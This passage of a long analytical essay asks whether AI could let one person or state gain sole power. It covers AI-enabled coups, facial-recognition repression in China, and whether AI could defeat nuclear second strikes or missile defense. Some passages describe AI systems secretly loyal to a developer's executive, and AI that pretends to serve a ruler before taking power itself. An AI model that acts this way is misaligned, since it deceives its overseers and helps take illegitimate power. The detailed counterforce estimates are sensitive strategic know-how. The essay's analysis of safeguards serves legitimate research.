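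An institution's leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him, and he might not need to break any rules to do so. In one example, a country buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a foreign power, and the head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first if he gives an illegal order.

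AI systems that appear to serve an institution could also be secretly loyal to someone else, most likely an executive of the company that developed them.

A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. AI companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and as of April 2025, no rule required them to tell the public what those models could do. Many employees have access today because the company needs them to develop the next model. If AI did that research, executives could manage with far fewer people. If progress became very fast, even a few months' head start could give those with access a lead in weapons.

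Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but even coup attempts are rare in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, the kind of expectation Singh's theory describes. This protects a democracy from coups only if its military relies on soldiers who have that loyalty and expectation.

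### Office work and robots

Some ways of taking power with AI require machines that can fight, while others require only desk work.

| Step towards sole rule | What it needs | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding legal loopholes, writing propaganda, enforcing laws selectively | Office work | Agents can do much of the searching and drafting; officials still decide |
| Planning political strategy better than any opponent | Office work, and much better AI than the opponents have | Agents are weaker at judgement than at tasks a program can check |
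| Identifying and following opponents | Office work, cameras and data | In use, for example by police in China |
| Running ministries whose staff might refuse | Office work on a very large scale | No government has replaced most of its civil servants |
| Replacing soldiers who might refuse | Robots and autonomous weapons | Drones are central to the war in Ukraine, but both armies still need people to direct them and hold ground |
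| Building a private army without the government noticing | Automated factories and general-purpose robots | The most distant step, since robots cannot yet do most manual work |

An elected leader could gain a lot of power by using AI only for office work. Governments often have legal powers that they do not fully use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every opponent's taxes and permits while leaving his friends alone. Each investigation might be lawful, and the president would not need any official to agree to a coup.

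AI that does office work could also influence soldiers without replacing them. In another of Davidson and colleagues' examples, most officers use the same AI adviser, and plotters who gain control of it make it tell them that the coup already has broad support. If Singh is right about how officers choose sides, this message might persuade them more effectively than a broadcast from a seized television station, because it would come from a source each officer trusted.

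A leader who dissolves a parliament may eventually have to order someone to clear the building. If only human soldiers can do it, they can refuse. Automating the office work involved in a takeover therefore increases the risk of one even before robot soldiers exist, but the ruler would still need the army.

Robots may become cheap before they become capable, and a ruler would still need human infantry until robots could do its work. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that operating a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour in early 2025 and would cost less than a dollar an hour once factories produce them in large numbers.

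### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI helps a government control its people predates AI agents. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines two sets of records from China. The first, drawn from a database of world news, covers 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. The second covers 28,023 contracts, out of almost three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019, in which police and other security agencies bought from firms that make facial-recognition AI. In one of these contracts, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

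Local security agencies bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after unrest. Police buy the most where they expect trouble, so those places could have more protests than others even if the technology prevented many. Comparing places with more and less of the technology would therefore be a misleading way to judge whether it worked.

Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which police purchases cannot affect. They identified weather conditions under which unrest is more common and asked whether these conditions had a smaller effect where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, let x measure how favourable the weather is to unrest and A how much facial recognition the local police have acquired. The expected amount of unrest then includes the term

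(a − bA)x.

The study found that facial recognition reduced unrest. Purchases by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no such effect, so the result is less likely to merely reflect differences in how rich or modern cities are.

This evidence is indirect. According to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, the researchers acknowledge that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest. News reports may also miss protests because China censors its press. However, the researchers argue that censors have generally not targeted local unrest, and a comparison with events reported by Radio Free Asia gave similar numbers. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

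Security agencies that bought more AI technology later hired fewer police officers, and a larger share of those hired went into skilled desk jobs. So AI reduced the number of people the government relied on for control but made the government more dependent on specialists. A specialist who runs the system for a whole city can do more damage by refusing to cooperate than one officer on patrol can.

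Repression also helped the industry that supplied it. Within two years of a first contract from an agency in a place with recent unrest, a firm was producing about 49% more software, including software for ordinary customers, and became three times as likely to begin exporting. Repression did not slow innovation in this industry, contrary to the common assumption that it does.

Descriptions of newer systems go beyond what has been measured. The National Endowment for Democracy (2025), an American foundation that supports democracy abroad, reports that Chinese "city brains" combine many streams of data to track what happens in a city, and warns that the authorities may use them to stop protests before they start. These systems may affect protest more than facial recognition does, particularly if AI agents can follow up on millions of images that no police force has the staff to examine, but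 nobody can infer the size of the effect from the older data.

### Taking over a nuclear-armed state from within

During the August 1991 coup attempt, the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads, but they were useless to both the plotters and Yeltsin because neither could threaten to destroy Moscow, the city they were fighting over. The outcome depended on whether soldiers would attack the Russian parliament building.

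Nuclear deterrence works between states. Citizens cannot threaten their own government with nuclear retaliation, and foreign governments do not risk nuclear war to protect them. Citizens' protection against a would-be dictator has been the possibility that soldiers, police and officials will refuse to help him. If Premise 3 is true, citizens would lose that protection even if nuclear arsenals did not change.

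A person who takes over a nuclear-armed state from within gains its weapons instead of having to overcome them. The more effective deterrence is, the better it protects him from foreign governments that want to restore the old constitution, because he would be fighting for his own survival and could accept a greater risk of nuclear war than they would.

The ruler would not automatically control the nuclear arsenal, because the command network includes people as well as equipment. The crews who guard and launch the weapons might refuse to recognise his authority. In selectorate theory's terms, they would be part of his winning coalition, the people whose support he needs to stay in power. But a foreign government could not count on their refusal, and even a modest chance that some crews would obey him would make an invasion reckless.

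Nuclear weapons may already have reduced rulers' dependence on their people. The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* (2026) recounts a familiar theory that democracy spread because guns made large armies of ordinary people decisive. A ruler who needed millions of riflemen had to give them a reason to fight. A nuclear arsenal protects a country from invasion with far fewer people, so its ruler depends less on the population's willingness to fight.

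The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. One commenter objected that longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of armoured cavalry by about 1500, centuries before most of Europe became democratic. Another pointed out that Athens depended on skilled rowers from its lower and middle classes, which fits the theory better. Weapons probably affected how much ordinary people could demand without determining what they got.

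Premise 3 is therefore enough for sole rule over one state, if the machines can both fight and do office work. Ruling the world is still much harder, because the new ruler would have one nuclear arsenal and the other eight nuclear-armed states would keep theirs. He would gain a government, an army and perhaps the world's best AI, and nobody in his own country could stop him from using them.

### Whom a ruler with machines would still need

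Commenters on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* disagreed about whether robots could keep control of a country. One argued that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel the people living there. The commenter reasoned that insurgents choose where to attack, and that a modern economy produces little for a government that people refuse to accept. The same commenter estimated, without giving a source, that governments lose such conflicts between 5% and 20% of the time.

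Another commenter replied that a ruler would not need acceptance if his wealth came from raw materials and automated factories, because he would have to protect only those places and could ignore the rest of the country. Which view is right depends on how much of the economy still needs people and how many of them the ruler is prepared to kill. Human soldiers have sometimes refused to carry out massacres, so replacing them with machines would make mass killing easier even while the economy still needed workers.

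The ruler would also depend on the AI itself. His winning coalition might shrink to a single system, which he could neither bribe nor easily check. A dictator with a thousand human supporters can survive betrayal by one of them, but this ruler might not survive betrayal by the system. Davidson and colleagues think that someone could stage a coup without realizing that his AI systems were only pretending to serve him. He might then rule until the systems took power for themselves.

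A ruler who plans to replace soldiers with robots also faces a risk before the robots are in place, because officers who expect to be replaced have a strong reason to act while they still command troops. But as in any plot, each officer will act only if he expects the others to. An open plan to make the army obey one person might unite them, but they might never find an occasion to act if the robots arrived through a series of purchases that each seemed necessary against a foreign enemy. Davidson and colleagues warn that war or the threat of war could lead armies to deploy such systems in a hurry.

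### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to build AI systems that obey the law over the leader. In the ten-battalion example, six robot battalions that refused unlawful orders would make a coup impossible instead of certain. They might be more dependable than human soldiers, because they would keep following the law even when they expected the other side to win.

Such a rule is difficult to write. During a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each claim that the law is on their side. If the AI follows what the people who wrote its rules intended, those people gain enormous power. If it follows a committee's rulings, the committee could stage a coup. If it relies on the text alone, someone may find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues do not resolve this problem, but they recommend testing the systems on a very large number of unusual cases before using them.

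Dividing control of autonomous weapons makes a mistake in the rules less dangerous. A different officer could command each group of weapons, or a large operation could require approval from several people and perhaps a court. A plotter would again have to persuade others, which would preserve the uncertainty that makes human coups difficult. Davidson and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising.

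Buying from several suppliers limits the damage that a disloyal one could do, but only if the suppliers are independent at every stage. If machines make up half of an army and three suppliers each provide a third of them, one supplier could misuse a sixth of the army. But if all three use the same company's AI to design and control their weapons, that company could misuse half of the army.

Independent auditors could look for concealed loyalties in a model, but only if they could examine its internals and training data. They would also need AI of comparable quality, which they would lack if one project were far ahead. Davidson and colleagues give this as one reason not to merge all advanced AI development into a single national project. They accept that such a project might be easier to protect from foreign spies, and they favor sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted bodies rather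 than with everyone.

Slowing the replacement of soldiers with robots gives other institutions time to react, but the share of the army already replaced matters more than the pace. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the remaining troops did not intervene, so the danger could begin long before robots make up most of the army. A state at war may also decide that it cannot accept the delay.

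A leader who wants to seize power may try to remove all these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues argue that he could not remove some of them on his own, and that other powerful people might join forces to keep the rest. They also think many people might try to take power only if the opportunity happened to arise, so even safeguards that a determined leader could remove might prevent most attempts.

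As of late 2026, written rules for AI models have advanced further than the other safeguards. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It compares this to past refusals by soldiers and officials. However, it covers general-access models and not necessarily those built for special purposes. Outside audits in the United States remain largely voluntary, and no major military power is publicly known to have divided command of autonomous weapons as Davidson and colleagues propose.

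Davidson and colleagues had hoped that contracts with AI companies would restrain governments, since a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. In February 2026, the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A government in this position can still look for another supplier with fewer restrictions.

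## Whether AI could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces

A state with an efficient government and an army of machines would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons. According to premise 4, AI could let it escape retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that an attacker could defeat a second strike by destroying the rival's whole arsenal, disabling the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or shooting down the missiles launched in response.

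Strategists call the complete destruction of an arsenal a "splendid first strike". Only a state has the forces to attempt one, so a person or small group would first have to gain control of a state. Depending on the country targeted, the attacker would have to destroy bombers, submarines at sea, missiles on trucks and missiles in underground silos, all at nearly the same time. The United States has no nuclear missiles on trucks, and Britain has only submarines.

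Even before the recent advances in AI, Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that strikes on a rival's nuclear forces were becoming easier. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their article, explains that governments protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. More accurate missiles can destroy hardened silos, better sensors can find hidden launchers, and arms reductions since the Cold War have left attackers with fewer targets.

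### Submarines at sea

A missile submarine on patrol is the hardest of these targets to find. It can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it and adds noise. According to Winter-Levy, modern submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

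Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, reviews other ways to find them and concludes that none would be enough alone.

| Sensor | What it detects | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | The submarine's own noise | Ocean noise drowns out quiet submarines |
| Active sonar | Echoes from the hull | Range of about 50–100 km; gives away the searching ship |
| Magnetometer | The metal hull's effect on the magnetic field | Range of a few hundred metres, or about 6 km for a Chinese detector developed in 2017 |
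| Satellite radar | The wake on the surface | Works poorly if the submarine is deep or slow; cannot see under sea ice |
| Satellite laser (lidar) | Light reflected from the hull | Reaches a depth of about 200 m; cannot see through cloud or sea ice |

These ranges are small compared with the ocean. A ship whose sonar reaches 100 kilometres covers about 31,000 square kilometres, so a navy would need more than 800 such ships to watch ten million square miles (about 26 million square kilometres) at once. With magnetometers that reach six kilometres, it would need about 230,000 of them. A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so making a magnetometer a thousand times more sensitive extends its range only tenfold.

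AI could help find a rival's nuclear forces by combining weak signals from many sensors. Suppose a submarine is in one of 1,000 squares of ocean. A sensor flags the right square 90% of the time, but also flags 1% of the empty squares. It produces about ten false alarms, so a flagged square has only an 8% chance of containing the submarine. If a second sensor with the same error rates flags the same square, and its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's, the chance rises to 89%.

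However, an attacker who waits for both sensors to agree will miss the submarine 19% of the time. Adding more sensors and looking repeatedly can reduce both kinds of error, unless the defender fools all the sensors at once, for instance with a decoy that plays a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. The defender could also jam the sensors or keep its submarines close to home, as Russia and China do, where its own ships can chase away intruders. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon passes on the unusual suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai if submarines became easy to find in the oceans.

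Winter-Levy and Pimpale both cite a recent study by Tom Stefanick that compares emerging ways of detecting, attacking and defending missile submarines. Stefanick expects both sides to improve over the next twenty years, but thinks the submarines will gain more and remain a reliable second-strike force. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is also sceptical of plans to track submarines with underwater drones. Small drones have little power, and communicating underwater is difficult. Even monitoring British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

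### American tracking of Soviet submarines

Missile submarines used to be easier to find. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, Soviet submarines had to come close to the United States because their missiles had a short range. Many had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the United States had installed a network of underwater microphones. At certain depths, sound can travel for hundreds of miles, so the microphones picked up even fairly quiet submarines. The microphones gave only a rough position, which aircraft and other submarines then narrowed down.

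By the 1980s, longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay in waters their own navy could defend. The United States responded by towing microphones behind ships and tapping Soviet undersea cables. Pimpale quotes a mid-1980s commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". According to the Belfer Center, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

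Winter-Levy accepts that the United States was better at finding a rival's nuclear forces than people usually admit, but says it was never good enough for a splendid first strike. Both can be true because an attacker who knew where every submarine was would still have had to sink them all and destroy more than a thousand silos before the rival could launch its missiles.

The Cold War record partly supports premise 4. The Soviet Union was a superpower with strong reasons to protect its submarines, yet it was slow to adapt for years at a time. But the American lead did not last. In 2018 a retired senior naval intelligence officer doubted that the United States could be highly certain of finding China's missile submarines at the start of a crisis, even though analysts generally consider those submarines noisier than Russia's.

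### Whether AI could make ocean-wide surveillance affordable

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that submarines have stayed hidden more because finding them is expensive than because it is physically difficult. A large fleet of radar satellites could search for wakes day and night, laser satellites could detect even stationary submarines in clear weather, and underwater drones could follow any submarines the satellites found. He expects AI-assisted research and development to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A state with a large enough lead in AI could then build the surveillance system in two to four years, while its rival would need at least five to seven years to build new submarines.

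His estimate of the savings draws on the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration and sales, and 31–51% on production. AI could do much of the research and development and nearly all of the administration and sales. But even if both became free, total spending would fall by only half to two-thirds. To make the hardware ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut production costs by about 70–80%.

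Pimpale thinks production costs could fall a long way because they include engineers' work and expensive components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, but its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, which AI could make cheaper. Pimpale expects AI to become good at mechanical and electrical engineering, though it is much weaker at them today than at programming. However, he concedes that mass production depends on practical knowledge that nobody has written down, which makes it hard to train AI for this work.

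Lower costs would let an attacker deploy many more sensors, but lasers still would not penetrate clouds or satellites see under sea ice. An attacker could wait for a clear day, but could not count on clear skies over every patrol area at a time of its choosing. Pimpale argues that an attacker might deploy new sensors faster than a defender could respond, leaving the defender's submarines vulnerable for a time. He doesn't claim that AI will inevitably make the oceans transparent.

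The system would also be hard to hide. Laser satellites of this kind are useful mainly for finding submarines, so rivals would see what the attacker was planning if it launched hundreds of them. Submarine crews might notice drones following them and could lead the drones past friendly warships or sensors, a tactic Soviet crews called "delousing".

### Missiles on trucks

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks. In a crisis, crews can hide these launchers in tunnels or under bridges and netting, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Sensors have improved a lot since then. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023) lists drones that can circle for long periods outside a country's airspace, radar satellites that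 track moving vehicles, and ground sensors that recognise vehicles by their vibrations.

AI is well suited to searching for mobile missile launchers. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China displays its launchers in parades, so there are plenty of pictures that could be used to train an AI system to recognise them. Pimpale considers launchers much easier to find than submarines. He thinks a state could already build a satellite network that continuously tracked trucks across a whole country, and says the United States plans to launch the first satellites for such a system in 2028.

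An attacker has to keep track of a launcher after finding it, because it may move before a missile arrives. A launcher that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere in an area of about 79 square kilometres ten minutes after a sighting. At 60 kilometres an hour, the area is 314 square kilometres. Roads and terrain reduce these figures, but doubling the speed still makes the search much harder. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that a disarming strike needs information in real time, which limits how much AI can help. Horowitz adds that passing the position to the attacking forces also takes time.

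Several countermeasures need little technology. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani cites a paper by Thomas MacDonald that suggests covering roads with netting, building decoy launchers and, in a crisis, destroying the attacker's satellites. If a defender with 100 launchers added 900 convincing decoys, the attacker would have ten times as many vehicles to destroy. Pimpale thinks a defender could, within months, cover patrol routes with metal mesh to block radar and cloth to block cameras. But he expects the attacker to keep responding until the defender has to build long tunnels and sealed shelters. The launchers would then no longer be cheap or free to roam, and a large attack might destroy the shelters.

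### Silos and accurate missiles

An attacker already knows where the silos are, but thick concrete and steel protect them, so a warhead has to land very close to destroy one. If it must land within 100 metres and half of the attacker's warheads do, each has a 50% chance of destroying its target. Halving the median miss distance to 50 metres raises that chance to 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%, assuming that misses follow a bell curve centred on the target, with equal spread in every direction.

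Some real missiles have improved even more. The Belfer Center puts the chance that a single American submarine-launched warhead would destroy a hardened silo at about 9% in 1985 and about 90% in 2017. Press puts the chance for two warheads together from the land-based Minuteman III at 79% in 1985 and about 96% now.

Planners used to send no more than two warheads at each silo, because one explosion could destroy other warheads as they arrived. Press argues that greater accuracy has largely removed this limit. The Belfer Center uses 200 silos as an example of a large arsenal. If each warhead independently has a 90% chance of destroying its target, sending one to each of the 200 silos would leave an average of 20 intact, and sending two would leave an average of 2. Sending three to each, or 600 in all, would give the attacker an 82% chance of destroying every silo.

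Greater accuracy also allows smaller explosions. An explosion's destructive radius grows with the cube root of its power, so an attacker whose missiles land twice as close to their targets can use warheads one-eighth as powerful. Pimpale estimates that a future strike on silos might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and fears that leaders would find this easier to accept.

These improvements came mostly from better guidance and fuses, without advanced AI. According to *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons*, the technology behind them is within reach of Russia, China, Pakistan and others. The vulnerability of silos therefore gives no lasting advantage to the state with the best AI. A defender can also launch its silo missiles before the attack arrives, if it is willing to risk starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. If the attacking missiles came from another continent, it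 would have up to half an hour to decide, but perhaps ten minutes if they came from submarines near its coast.

### How certain an attacker could be

An attacker that can probably destroy any given weapon may still be unlikely to destroy them all. If the chance of destroying each weapon is p, and success against one does not depend on success against another, the chance of destroying all n weapons is p^n.

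| Targets | Chance of destroying each | Chance of destroying all | Chance needed against each for a 95% chance of destroying all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 submarines | 95% | 60% | 99.5% |
| 100 truck launchers | 99% | 37% | 99.95% |
| 200 silos, three warheads each | 99.9% | 82% | 99.97% |

An attacker that had to destroy all three groups would succeed 18% of the time. Missing even one submarine could be disastrous, since Winter-Levy says that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, though many carry far fewer. If ten submarines each carried 200, the 95% success rate against them would leave an average of 100 warheads intact.

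The chance of destroying all ten submarines depends heavily on whether the attacks on them succeed or fail independently. Suppose an attacker tracks them all with the same AI system, which has a 95% chance of working against every submarine and a 5% chance of working against none. The chance of complete success rises from 60% to 95%, but a failure now leaves all ten submarines, with up to 2,000 warheads. If half of the risk of failure is shared across the ten submarines and half is independent, the chance of complete success is about 75%. An average of half a submarine survives in each case. Shared errors therefore make complete success more likely, but they also raise the chance that many submarines survive. A defender that finds a way to fool the tracking system can also use it to protect every submarine.

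Experts disagree about how much risk is enough to deter an attack. Those Press calls optimists think that even a small chance of terrible retaliation will stop a rational leader. Pessimists answer that deterrence also has to work against leaders who are enraged or desperate, so retaliation must be nearly certain. Most nuclear-armed governments have sided with the pessimists when designing their forces. China was long an exception, but it has recently been building a force that could reliably survive an attack.

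Many academics agree with Waltz that destroying nine-tenths of a large arsenal achieves little, but the American government has long planned to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war. Winter-Levy explains in the 80,000 Hours interview that the government does this because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who thinks this way may still want AI that can't guarantee a perfect strike.

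### What intelligence cannot supply

The calculations above assume that the attacker knows its chances. Fearon argues that even a superintelligence could not know them, because it would lack some of the necessary information. If a general chooses a route of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the route before he gives the order. A submarine captain could choose a course in the same way. If a submarine is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 squares and no sensor has detected it, a superintelligence's best guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, the same as anyone else's.

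But moving at random only makes a submarine's course hard to predict. A drone that is already following the submarine can keep tracking it without predicting its course. This argument therefore holds only as long as submarines remain hard to detect.

Fearon also cites Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining the data from all the sensors may be computationally intractable, even with quantum computers. A problem is intractable if the work of solving it grows so quickly with its size that no realistic computer could finish. For example, if each of 50 objects could be a launcher or a decoy, there are more than a quadrillion combinations, and ten more objects multiply that number by about a thousand. Fearon says that, on Geist's account, a defender could make the problem as hard as it liked by adding decoys and other deception. *What Even Superintelligent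 Computers Can't Do* (2025), a later paper by Geist and Alvin Moon, discusses further limits that follow from physics and the theory of computation.

But an attacker does not have to examine every combination, because it can look for signs that distinguish a launcher from a decoy, such as its weight or the heat of its engine. More generally, when a problem is intractable in the worst case, a computer can often solve typical cases, either exactly or approximately. Intractability would rule out a splendid first strike only if real defences produced the hard cases and approximate answers were not good enough. The second condition is quite plausible, since an attacker could lose several cities through a single mistake about a submarine. Winter-Levy mentions Geist's argument but is not sure that he would make so strong a claim.

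Fearon's argument about testing is more persuasive. Operators of a national air traffic system can learn from millions of flights. A disarming strike would involve thousands of steps, many of them never done before, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. To be 95% confident that an operation works at least 99% of the time, an attacker would need about 300 successful trials in a row. It could run simulations instead, but their results would depend on assumptions about what the defender had hidden and how its crews would behave.

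An attacker could still test many of the parts. It could fire missiles at a test range, try to track its own submarines, and check its tracking of a rival's fleet by comparing the number of submarines it is following at sea with the number missing from port. The American admiral's "body count" was a check of this kind. But an attacker cannot count weapons it does not know exist, and Fearon suggests that a worried state could hide nuclear weapons in the oceans, in distant orbits or even inside the attacker's own country.

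These arguments show that a leader could not be sure of success, but they do not rule it out. Fearon himself concludes only that AI is unlikely to produce "high confidence" in a strike against a state with well-protected forces. Suppose an AI system estimates that a strike has a 99% chance of success. If the president thinks there is a 10% chance that the system has overlooked something that would ruin the attack, he should put the chance of success at about 89%. A president who trusted the system completely would underestimate the risk of failure.

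### Whether a sudden lead would leave time for counters

Most of the defender's countermeasures take time. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on how fast a state can turn AI progress into a military advantage and how fast its rivals can adapt. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, the leading state might be able to strike before its rivals had adapted.

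If a state's AI suddenly became much better at analysing the images and signals the state already collects, its rivals might not know they needed to respond, because nothing would be visible from outside. Such a breakthrough would be more dangerous than a plan to fill the oceans with sensors, which rivals could watch for years. It would be most useful against truck launchers, for which good data already exist, and less useful against submarines, which existing sensors often do not detect.

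A surprise attack in peacetime would also face far fewer hidden targets. Pimpale points out that Russia and China normally keep their truck launchers in garrisons, and that most countries have only some of their missile submarines at sea. If three submarines were at sea, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each would destroy all three 86% of the time, and one with a 99% chance would do so 97% of the time. At 95%, the attacker would face a 14% risk of retaliation even if everything else went perfectly. In the earlier example of bidding in nuclear risk, that would be too much for a state that could accept 5%, but not for a ruler who wanted the prize enough to accept 33%.

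The defender could remove much of this advantage without new technology, by sending more submarines to sea and launchers onto the roads. An attacker would therefore have to keep its preparations secret, but Pimpale expects them to take months and involve several branches of the armed forces, and any leak could put the defender on alert. The defender's countermeasures also carry risks. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and letting junior commanders launch missiles, in case an attack cuts them off from their leaders, makes an unauthorised launch more likely.

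The attacker's own institutions would also slow it down. Winter-Levy argues that armed forces seldom adopt a technology as quickly as engineers develop it, because they have to test it, train people and rewrite their plans. AI agents could shorten the planning, but not the sea trials or satellite launches. A leader would have to decide how much testing to skip before risking the country on the technology.

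Whether a disarming strike could work also depends on the target. The Belfer Center expects the most powerful countries to keep arsenals that can survive an attack, and weaker countries with few weapons to find this harder. A strike on North Korea is therefore more plausible than one on Russia. But a state that wanted to rule the world would have to disarm every nuclear-armed country that refused to submit, and after the first attack the others would put their forces on alert. If it attacked all eight other nuclear-armed countries at once, with an independent 90% chance of disarming each, it would have only a 43% chance of disarming them all.

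## Whether AI could block retaliation

An attacker that failed to destroy all of its victim's nuclear weapons might still escape retaliation by shooting down the missiles fired in return or blocking the order to fire them. Either ability would also make a first strike easier, because the strike would not have to destroy every weapon. A missile defense that can stop twenty missiles is of little use against the whole Russian arsenal, but it might be enough after a strike that left Russia with twenty.

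### Telling warheads from decoys

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop such missiles, divides the flight into three phases. In the boost phase, the engines burn for three to five minutes. In midcourse, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the terminal phase, it falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute, so a defense that relied on this phase would need interceptors near every city.

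The existing American defence against ICBMs is designed to intercept warheads in midcourse. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and the American Physical Society expects it to cost around $90 billion. Midcourse leaves time for more than one shot, but the system has to tell warheads from decoys. In the near-vacuum of space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the retaliating state can release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them. If ten missiles each released a warhead and nine convincing decoys, 44 interceptors would face 100 objects. Sankaran and Fetter note that the United States has not shown that its system can defeat simple countermeasures that cost far less than an ICBM.

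AI might detect small differences in how warheads and decoys move or cool. But in the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy points out that it would need reliable data on the decoys, which rivals have good reason to hide. Rivals could also stage misleading missile tests for the attacker's sensors to record. The attacker might not discover that its AI had learned to identify warheads incorrectly until rivals launched real ones.

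### Why one missile could require 1,600 interceptors

A missile is easier to identify in the boost phase, when it is a single large object with a bright exhaust and has not yet released any decoys, but it is hard to reach in time. Ships and aircraft cannot safely get close to launch sites deep inside Russia or China. Interceptors in orbit can pass over any country, but at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth.

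The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* illustrates the problem by citing an estimate that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to destroy one Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel North Korean ICBM. The figure comes from the American Physical Society, which wrote "at least 1600". An earlier study by the society, reported by the Carnegie Endowment in 2003, had already reached this number for a single solid-fuel missile of a kind that North Korea did not yet have.

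The estimate depends mainly on how much time an interceptor has to reach the missile. The Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds. The shield needs about 30 seconds to detect it, because the missile first has to climb above any clouds, and another 15 to calculate where it is going. The interceptor must hit it no later than 165 seconds after launch, which leaves 120 seconds of flight. The older Hwasong-15 burns liquid fuel for longer and leaves 220 seconds. An interceptor that accelerates at ten times the force of gravity to four kilometres a second travels only about half as far in 120 seconds as in 220. Against the Hwasong-18, each interceptor therefore protects about a quarter of the area, so the shield needs four times as many.

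| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These estimates favor the shield by assuming that every interceptor works and that North Korea uses no countermeasures. Even then, the shield would leave Alaska and some northern cities unprotected. Even a successful hit may not destroy the warhead, which could fall short of its target and explode in another country.

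The number of missiles launched together matters because interceptors elsewhere in orbit take about 200 seconds to move into position. A first strike could help the shield by leaving the victim with a few scattered launchers that fire at different times. But a surviving submarine could fire many missiles in quick succession from one place, and stopping that kind of attack requires the most interceptors in orbit.

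AI could shorten the calculations before an interceptor launches, but not the time the missile takes to climb above the clouds. The American Physical Society's *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025) mentions that machine learning might let interceptors launch earlier, but does not estimate by how much. If AI eliminated the 15 seconds of calculation, an interceptor would have 135 seconds to fly instead of 120. It would reach about 15% further, and the number needed against one Hwasong-18 would fall from 1,600 to roughly 1,200.

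*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) considers a more optimistic case, in which better sensors and automation let interceptors fire 15 seconds after a launch. Nobody would then have time to decide whether to fire, and the system might attack a peaceful space rocket.

The victim could also build missiles that burn faster. Stein and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Garwin, who argued in 1990 that the Soviet Union could build missiles with a burn time of only 100 seconds. An interceptor would have about 50 seconds to reach such a missile, and by the same rough arithmetic, stopping just one would take more than 10,000 interceptors.

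### The state of Golden Dome

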